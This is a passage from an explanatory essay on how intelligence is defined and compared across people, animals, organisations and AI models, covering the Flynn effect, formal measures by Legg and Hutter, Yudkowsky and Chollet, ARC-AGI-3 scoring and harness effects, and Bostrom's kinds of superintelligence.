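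Both sides can accept this story, though they emphasise different parts of it. Henrich, in *What makes us smart* (2023), quotes Pinker's earlier claim that inventions happen because some person "racks his brain" and argues that this gives individual brains too much credit. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, reconstructs the argument about explorers: if one smart local had reasoned out how to make a hunting arrow, smart Europeans should have been able to do so too. But he thinks that Henrich, like everyone else, leaves "cultural evolution" rather mysterious. The argument also doesn't rule out that reasoning produced every part of the method. If a thousand people over a thousand years had each reasoned out one small piece, no explorer could have rebuilt the whole in two winters.

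Pinker has called cultural evolution a bad metaphor. Henrich replies that its theorists describe how individuals learn and then calculate how a population of such learners changes over time. These calculations address a real subject, but they don't settle how much reasoning each learner does. Richerson and Boyd give individual intelligence a key role, and claim only that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over generations, can outdo any single genius.

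### What isolated bands show

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that human achievements depend substantially on a better brain, and not only on our belonging to a huge collective. He pointed to small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, whose skills far exceed those of any ape.

Forager bands may be less isolated than they look. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, report that foragers often move between camps and live with many people they aren't related to, so an idea can spread well beyond the band that had it. Tasmania was cut off for thousands of years, and Boyd and colleagues say that its people's tools became simpler as a result. But Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Henrich et al*, object to explaining such archaeological records by population size, although they don't deny that population size can affect culture.

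Even a completely isolated human band inherits language, fire and thousands of years of knowledge. The Polar Inuit still built snow houses and sewed skin clothing after they lost the kayak. Any comparison between such a band and apes therefore includes the effects of culture as well as of the brain.

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua provide a closer test of what a human brain does with less inherited culture. They grew up without a sign language and invented their own gestures to communicate with their families. They held jobs and used money, but they had no number words. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that they couldn't reliably match a row of more than three objects with another row of the same number. They had ordinary human brains and lived among people who counted, but they apparently needed to inherit a list of number words to count themselves. They did invent a system of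 gestures, though, which no ape has done, and this suggests that Bostrom was right about part of the difference.

### The Flynn effect

The rise in test scores over the twentieth century raises the same question about people who lived only a few generations apart. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 IQ points per decade. If gains like these extended back to 1900, the average person then would have had an IQ between 50 and 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. James Flynn, after whom the rise is named, thought this was absurd, since people in 1900 ran farms and businesses well.

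Scores rose least on tests of knowledge, where they should have risen most if people had simply learned more facts. Pietschnig and Voracek found gains of 4.1 points per decade on tests of fluid intelligence and 2.1 on tests of crystallized intelligence. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about how two things are alike, but only about four on vocabulary and two on arithmetic.

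In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn attributed this to a change in how people look at the world. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, a modern child says that both are mammals. A child in 1900 was more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That was the fact that mattered on a farm, but "mammals" is the answer that earns marks on the test. School and modern work have taught people to classify things, to reason about cases they have never met, and to use what Flynn called shorthand abstractions, such as "percentage", "placebo" and "natural selection".

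Flynn argued that we are more intelligent than our ancestors in the sense that we have developed abilities that let us deal better with the complexity of the modern world, but not in the sense that our brains have more potential at conception.

The psychologist Richard Lynn thought the first part was wrong, or at least incomplete. He attributed the gains to better nutrition, which he argued had given people healthier brains and so more raw capacity, just as it had made them taller. Flynn objected that Dutch men whose mothers had starved in the famine of 1944–45 scored as well at 19 as other Dutch men. Nutrition may still explain some of the gains in places where many children had been badly fed.

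Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that people from different generations with the same underlying ability could be expected to score differently on some parts of a test. If so, a rise in scores can't be read simply as a rise in the abilities that the test measures within one generation. Part of it could come from familiarity with tests (Cattell's *t*) or a greater willingness to guess.

Genes are an unlikely cause of the changes in average intelligence test scores between generations. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that military conscripts' scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared among brothers, so a change in which families had more children can't have caused it.

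Flynn seems to me too generous to neither side; the twentieth century mostly left people better equipped.

### Where the mind ends

The people of 2000 did better partly because of concepts they had learned and carried in their heads. It is less clear how to count the things a person uses that are outside the head.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are part of the mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They count the notebook as part of his mind only because he always has it with him, can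 consult it easily and trusts what he finds, so a book in a distant library wouldn't qualify.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. A pencil helps the conference organiser keep track of her seven rules, but the pencil doesn't think. They may be right about what a mind is, but someone comparing two minds can often avoid the question by stating which aids each may use in the test. A clinic hiring a doctor should let candidates use their reference books, since they will have them at work, but an expedition that might lose its baggage should test candidates without them. The same choice arises for AI models, which usually work inside a harness, the software that manages their memory and tools.

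Colleagues are harder to include. If the older doctor is allowed to phone a specialist, a good result could show that he has the skill of knowing whom to ask, or only that the specialist is good. Physical abilities are also a problem, because a surgeon who loses her hands can achieve much less than before, but few people would call her less intelligent. So accumulated capacity can't include everything that helps someone reach a goal.

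The boundary between a person's own ability and their tools can also move. Children who learn to calculate on an abacus begin by sliding real beads, but after enough practice many can do the sums on an imagined abacus, often while their fingers still twitch as if moving the beads. A child tested without the abacus in the first month loses most of their ability at arithmetic, but a few years later can calculate without it.

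## Measures of intelligence and the rankings they give

A teacher comparing two children at arithmetic has to decide whether they may use an abacus, how long they may take, and whether to allow for a child having had less practice. Researchers who define intelligence with a formula have to make the same decisions for every possible task, and they have made different choices.

### Adding up success

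Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would cover people, dogs, flies and chatbots alike. They read dozens of informal definitions and took from them the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which picks each action based on everything it has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward, as a game might return a new board and a point for winning. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

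The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent that failed completely in the first would need perfect results in 1,024 environments like the second to make up for it. Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

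Deep Blue scores low on this measure. It is superb at chess, but the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, and it is useless in every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and chooses that action 90% of the time. They rank the simple program below a version that also takes into account one step further back. In an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", the version with the longer memory can learn to alternate and the other can't. This improvement comes from extra memory, but a better method could also raise Υ, so the total doesn't distinguish cleverness from raw capacity.

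Legg and Hutter deliberately left any penalty for using resources out of their measure, Υ. They called such a penalty "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous because every real system already has limited resources, and wrong because of cases like a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Most people probably do use the word that way, but they would also want to know how the rat did so much with so little. Υ doesn't reflect that efficiency, since it gives the rat and the person the same value.

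Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find *K*(μ) for every environment. *K*(μ) also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the rules would take only a few bits, and Deep Blue would move up the ranking. Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the language could reorder agents, but they expected this to matter little for very capable agents if the language was simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that without a restriction of this kind, the choice of language can change the results drastically, and they concluded that the measure is subjective.

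### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that does charge for resources. He started with how improbably good the outcome is:

optimization power = log₂(*N* ÷ *n*)

*N* is the number of possible outcomes, and *n* is the number that the agent prefers at least as much as the one it got. To estimate intelligence, he divided this by the resources the agent used.

The conference organiser in the earlier example had 40,320 possible orders for her eight speakers, and only one satisfied all seven rules. If she finds it, she scores log₂40,320, or about 15.3 bits. A colleague who settles for an order that is only among the best 2,520 scores log₂16, or 4 bits. But if she takes 30 minutes and he takes five, she scores 0.51 bits a minute and he scores 0.8, so he ranks higher by bits per minute even though his order breaks at least one rule.

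Dividing a score by the resources used favours whoever stops early, because the last improvements to a plan are often the hardest. A thermostat that keeps a room in one of 16 temperature bands gets 4 bits for almost no computing. Yudkowsky required intelligence to work across many domains, which rules out the thermostat, but somebody then has to choose the domains and combine the results.

It isn't obvious what to divide by, either. A computer might get more bits per minute than a person but fewer per watt, and there is no fixed way to convert minutes into watts. Luck is also a problem when the measure is applied to a single outcome, since someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery gets about 20 bits without thinking. Legg and Hutter avoid this by using expected reward. In one of their examples, a person is offered twenty $10 notes one at a time, and the only sensible answer seems to be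 "yes". He doesn't know that anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth will be shot. A dim person who says "no" to that note survives, but surviving doesn't make him more intelligent.

### Dividing by experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a developer can "buy" as much skill as she likes by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

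*I* = Avg over tasks [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(*C*) · *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough and ω is how much we value reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, a sequence of training situations that gets the system to that level, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. *GD*, the generalization difficulty, compares the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly with the shortest one that is good enough on the test. It is the share of the second program that would still have to be written, given the first program and everything the system started with. If the training solution already works on the test, *GD* is zero and the task contributes nothing.

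*P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contained before training. *E* is the relevant new information it received during training, measured on the same scale. Information the system has already absorbed doesn't count again. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten of a hundred lessons, only those ten count toward its *E*, while all hundred count for a slow learner that was still learning from the rest.

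Suppose two systems reach the same standard on a task where *GD* is 0.5, and both started with priors of 0.1. One received 0.4 of experience and the other 0.9. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. For the same reason, a person who learned chess from a few thousand games could rank above AlphaZero. If the older doctor could no longer learn, his skill would add nothing to his score. Chollet treats skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

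Chollet's formula comes closest to cleverness as noticing what matters, since it measures how much a system gets out of what it has seen. But it doesn't adjust for raw capacity. A system that computes for a year on each example may learn more from it than one that computes for a second, and the formula counts only the example. Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as possible additions. He also doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. The user chooses the tasks and the values of ω, and the shortest programs are as impossible to compute as Legg and Hutter's *K*(μ).

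### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a more practical approach to measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can. It tests ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. The abilities come from a standard psychological theory that grew out of Cattell's work. A system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten gets 100%. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, at 57%.

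GPT-5's profile is more informative than its total of 57%. It did well in knowledge and mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a system with moderate scores everywhere could have got the same total. The list gives credit for raw capacity (speed and working memory) and accumulated capacity (knowledge), but doesn't measure how much of either a system needed to reason well. It also leaves out anything that people can't do. The equal weights are simple, but it's hard to see why hearing should count as much as reasoning.

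### Three systems and three winners

Three invented systems illustrate the choice between these measures. System A solves 90 of 100 test problems after practising on 10,000, and uses 1,000 units of computing per test problem. System B solves 60 after practising on 100, and uses 500 units per problem. System C solves 50 after practising on 1,000, and uses 10 units per problem.

| System | Problems solved | Solved per 100 practice problems | Solved per 1,000 units of computing |
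|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 60 | **60** | 1.2 |
| C | 50 | 5 | **50** |

A ranks first on score, B on score per practice problem, and C on score per unit of computing. A ranks last on both ratios.

The columns are much simpler than the published formulas. Legg and Hutter would test the systems in every computable environment, not on one set of problems. Yudkowsky would measure how improbable each result was, so solving a hard problem could score higher than solving several easy ones. Chollet would account for what each system knew before it practised and how different the test was from the practice.

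He also thinks we can't meaningfully compare learning efficiency between systems that end up at very different levels of skill. Most of A's 10,000 practice problems may have been wasted. If A could already solve 50 test problems after practising on 40, while B needed 80 to do the same, A would be the better learner, despite its poor ratio in the table. To compare them, one would have to stop each system when it could solve 50 and count how many problems it had practised on.

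C's ratio can mislead as well. C could make 50 attempts with the computing that B uses on one problem. If those attempts differ and wrong answers are easy to recognise, C might overtake both A and B. If C makes the same mistake every time, the extra attempts don't help, and a buyer who needs 80 problems solved would have to choose A.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3 puts a version of Chollet's idea into practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026. It consists of 135 small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

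The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. If people typically need *h* moves to complete a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² for that level. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as people do therefore gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. (An AI can earn a little extra for beating people on a level, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.)

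Suppose people need 10 moves for each of five levels. An AI takes 10, 20, 20 and 50 moves for the first four and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.04 and 0, and the weighted average is about 16%, although it completes 80% of the levels.

The score counts only moves, so an AI can reason for as long as it likes between them without losing points. The score therefore reflects how much experience the AI uses, but not how much computing it uses or what priors it starts with. The designers tried to make priors equal by avoiding words, numbers and familiar symbols, and using only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

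That works only if developers haven't trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation thinks something similar had already happened with its two earlier tests. When the foundation was checking Google's Gemini 3, the model correctly referred to colours by the numbers those tests use for them, although neither the tests nor the numbers appeared in its instructions.

Most people would score below 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who didn't. Someone who takes 1.4 times as many moves as the baseline loses about half the marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

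Small changes in the rules may have affected the first ranking, though the order hardly mattered because every model scored below 1%. At launch the baseline was the second-best result among the ten people, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place with 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. In April the foundation published a revised paper that used the easier baseline and put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The new baseline can't be the only reason the scores changed, because it could only raise the score for a given set of moves, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

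### Which score belongs to the model

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
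| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard set-up discarded this reasoning, so its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again after every move. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

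Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move but keeps its notes, rather like the amnesiac Clive Wearing with a notebook. People with normal memory remember why they made their last move, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure for comparing Astra with them. It is also a better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, which also keep its reasoning. For comparing Astra with other companies' models, 62.7% is better because ARC Prize gave them all the same interface. ARC Prize also argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and a person with amnesia who kept excellent notes would certainly be showing a kind of cleverness.

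Both scores measure the model together with the software that runs it. A language model produces a reply and stops, so other software has to show it the next picture and decide what it remembers. A tester has to specify which memory the model may use, as with the doctor's reference books.

Comparisons across harnesses are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores came from different set-ups and different sets of games, and the public games are easier.

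TNW has strong evidence for crediting the harness. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. Sol also had its reasoning kept and its history summarised but scored only 38.3% on the easier games, so these memory settings can't explain most of Astra's score. They also contain no information about the games.

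Other harnesses do contain such information. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In the first game, people had supplied much of the cleverness. Chollet makes the same distinction. According to The Decoder, he objects to harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost.

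In the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. Astra may have overtaken them partly because it invented a shorthand for each game in its notes, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. S.F. grouped digits into race times in much the same way.

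If the score took resources into account, people would win easily. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore does better than typical human players when measured by moves but far worse when measured by money, just as A scores higher than C but uses more computing. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

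### Why human test scores go together

IQ tests also mix many kinds of problem and weight them somewhat arbitrarily, yet they rank people fairly consistently. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as French and music. Psychologists have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests since. They summarise it with a *general factor*, or *g*, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 50% of that variation when the tests are diverse.

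Psychologists disagree about what produces *g*. Spearman thought it was one underlying power, something like mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that scores would correlate because any two tests share some of them. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that *g* could also appear if abilities helped each other to grow, for example if reading well made it easier for a child to learn history. All three accounts predict similar correlations, so finding *g* doesn't by itself show that people have more or less of a single thing.

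*g* describes how people differ. People have the same kind of brain and grow up in broadly similar ways, which may be why a person's score on a test of one ability helps predict their scores on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary has usually worked out many of the words from context, which takes some reasoning. A spelling checker has an even larger vocabulary, but only because a programmer gave it a list. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that psychologists can assume a person taking an IQ test has more than a set of special tricks for answering IQ questions, but that a program might have nothing else.

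Language models have something like a general factor. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) looked at 591 models on 12 tests and found that scores on the tests were positively correlated and that larger models tended to do better overall. This is useful for comparing language models with each other, but it isn't enough to compare a model with a person, since their strengths could be quite different.

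OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Yet Sol scored only 38.3% on puzzle games, even with improved memory settings, which is below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. We would expect a person who had solved the conjecture to be good at such games.

### When one mind is better at everything

We could avoid choosing weights by ranking one mind above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, because it leaves some pairs unranked. If only problem-solving counts, A is above B and B is above C. Once practice and computing count as well, none of the three is above any other, because each is best at something.

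With many tasks, a partial order leaves almost everyone unranked. Suppose one mind has a 95% chance of beating another on any given task, and the tasks are independent. Its chance of winning on all of 100 tasks is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real results are correlated, which makes winning every task more likely, but a single weakness is still enough to prevent it. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, could remember the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students could. A strict partial order would therefore have left those students unranked against him, though other researchers later found that people could match him with practice.

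If we include every possible environment, the partial order can't rank any mind above another. If two minds would act differently in some situation, one environment could put them in that situation and reward only what the first does, and another could reward only what the second does. So we have to leave some environments out, or weight them, to rank one mind above another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that no single scale of intelligence exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, they argue, any formula that combines them into one number will be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. Humans can't serve as the standard,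 because we are also good at only some things in some places. For example, we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or carry out our plans in interstellar space.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a *strange intelligence* because they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly anyone would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. In their view, one ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people do. They also think a high IQ score doesn't show that a system can do everything that people with such scores usually can. Sol fits this description well. Astra closed that gap within about two months, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect others to remain for as long as AI and human minds work differently.

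No single set of weights is correct, but we can still say which of two minds is more intelligent when almost any reasonable weights would put them in the same order. Suppose one mind scores 90, 80 and 70 on three kinds of task and another scores 60, 50 and 75. The first has the higher weighted average unless the third task gets more than 86% of the weight, which few people would think reasonable. But if one mind scored 90 and 20 on two tasks and the other scored 20 and 90, their order would depend entirely on which task got more weight.

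### The ordinary word

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander defends everyday talk about intelligence by comparing it to strength. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. The word is useful shorthand because these abilities tend to go together, even if it doesn't settle whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but lose the fight. Similarly, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

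Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in one hand correlates with grip strength in the other at 0.76. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is reasonable to find this low for the best chess player in the world, or high for someone whose only qualification was being good at chess.

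Alexander accepts that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win fights, people could fairly give up the word "strength". His disagreement with Chilson and Schwitzgebel is therefore partly about a factual question, how closely abilities go together across different kinds of mind. He points out that people do better than chimpanzees on both parts of the SAT, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2. But people chose the SAT's tasks for people, and its two sections sample only a small part of what minds can do. Sol's results suggest that abilities can go together much less closely when a person is compared with an AI model.

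Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject a single scale of intelligence in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though their argument that superintelligence would probably kill everyone might seem to need one. They also accept that greater intelligence may not always bring more power and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they write that there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2008 formula, which gives a number only after someone has chosen which domains and resources to count. Almost any reasonable choice would put people ahead of chimpanzees, even if the chimpanzee Ayumu kept his memory record.

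## What would make a superintelligence "super"

A machine that beat people at nearly every kind of thinking would rank above us on almost any reasonable weighting of those abilities, much as we rank above chimpanzees. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three ways a machine could reach that level.

A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a detailed copy of a human brain running as software on fast hardware. At a million times normal speed, the copy would get through a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. If someone knocked a cup off a table, the copy would have more than four days, by its own sense of time, to think before the cup hit the floor.

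A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many general fields. It does best at work that can be split into parts. Its builders could improve it by adding minds or by organising the existing ones better.

A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person, and much better. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, for example, wrote best-selling books but couldn't recognise faces, sometimes including his own. Thinking faster would hardly have helped him. There may be other abilities that every human lacks and a quality superintelligence could have.

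In her reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, the researcher Katja Grace compares these forms to three ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Baking faster takes raw capacity, and so does baking more if it only requires extra ovens. Baking a better cake from the same ingredients in the same time takes cleverness. But a better cake can also come from a recipe the baker's grandmother perfected, which is accumulated capacity, so "quality" doesn't always mean cleverness.

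None of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence is defined by accumulated capacity. A system that reasoned no better or faster than a person, but had a few hundred extra years of human knowledge, could well meet his definition without clearly fitting any of the three forms.

Quality can also depend on raw capacity. Bostrom thinks machines could clearly have much better working memory than people, who can hold only four or five chunks. Grace isn't sure why this is clear. If working memory is like scrap paper, people can already add to it by writing things down. If a mind has to relate the items to one another, holding more of them could take much more processing. Going from five items to nine raises the number of pairs from 10 to 36, which is manageable, but it raises the number of possible orders from 120 to 362,880. A machine might therefore need thousands of times more processing to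 make full use of four extra places. A participant in the guide's discussion suspected that this is why human working memory is so small.

### Companies and countries

Grace also asked whether some superintelligences already exist. Boeing can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and governments run countries. If superintelligence is judged by performance, these organisations seem to have a claim to it.

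One answer is that companies are too slow. Grace imagines someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as anyone could protect their own gum, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it chose the procedures and incentives that put an employee by the door. Target can therefore use its accumulated capacity quickly but is slow to work out anything new.

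Bostrom's definition gives another answer, since it requires a collective superintelligence to far exceed today's organisations as well as today's individuals. This rules out Boeing, but Grace finds the standard strange because, if it rises whenever organisations improve, it is hard to see why anything special should happen when a system reaches it.

A participant in the discussion replied that Wal-Mart and South Korea are both more general than any living person and better at steering events, but that neither is likely to become unbeatable or to improve itself explosively, which are the possibilities that interest Bostrom. This is probably a fair account of Bostrom's interests. But the participant concedes that organisations may already be more intelligent than individuals, and argues only that they are less alarming.

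Organisations don't beat individuals at everything, though. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played chess against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. The voters together played far better than most of them could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. He said he had never put so much effort into a game.

How much extra minds help depends on the job. In Grace's example, someone who thought and typed ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. If ten people searched separately instead, and each needed between nine and eleven minutes, the first to finish would still take about nine. She suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, and at least as well. Groups also benefit when their members know different things and approach problems differently,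 but one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

A collective such as science may not advance faster as it grows. A participant in the same discussion claimed that between 1800 and 2000 the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, while the number of significant advances hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since researchers can read only a tiny share of what others publish. Others thought the easy discoveries had already been made. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments needed little more than a sheet, some wires and a low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment might need two sheets with another material between them, all perfectly clean.

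The figures came from lists of famous advances, which may have room for only a limited number of names. If organisation were the whole problem, we could also shrink science to its size in the 1700s without losing anything, which is hard to believe. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a million copies of a good scientist would make a million times as many discoveries.

### Could a person with a pencil think anything?

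The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be better than ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, so another mind could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with computers. A note in Bostrom's book also raises the argument from universal computation. It has two premises and a conclusion:

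1. A universal computer can compute anything that is computable, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper and time is a universal computer.
3. So no mind can think anything that a person could not.

The first premise goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other if its tape held a description of that machine. To apply this to minds, we also have to assume that thinking is computation, which some people, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, deny. But a superintelligence on an ordinary digital computer would work by computation, so Turing's machine could imitate it even if Penrose is right about human minds.

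The second premise is harder to satisfy because people make mistakes. If a woman working through a program by hand gets one step in a thousand wrong, her chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly is less than one in 20,000. She can reduce the risk by repeating each step and taking the majority result. If she does each step eleven times, she has about a 95% chance of completing 10¹⁴ steps without an error, provided her mistakes are independent and she always counts the results correctly. So errors don't defeat the argument, though correcting them takes time.

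She doesn't have that time. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the human brain's processing power was 10¹⁴ operations a second. At one step a second, without sleep, she would need about three million years to work through one second of that brain's activity, and about 35 million with the eleven repetitions. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* also pointed out that just copying out a computer's working memory by hand could take longer than a lifetime. For 16 gigabytes, at two characters a second, it would take about 250 years.

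Deutsch could reply that she may use a computer, or pass the work on to her descendants. That keeps the premise true in principle, but it also shows how little universality requires. A home computer from 1980 with an endless supply of disks is universal too. If universality made minds equal in everything but speed and memory, that computer would differ from Einstein only in speed and memory, whatever program it was running.

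Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion is too strong. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. His answers may be perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle's critics replied that the man, the rulebook and the paper together might understand Chinese, but that wouldn't mean the man does. Similarly, the woman could write down every step of a superintelligence's reasoning without having its thoughts.

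### Running a procedure and finding it

She would also need a program to follow. By Hippke's estimate, desktop processors from 1994 could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level, but nobody had written it yet. Two computers with the same hardware can run the same programs, but one may be running a better program than the other.

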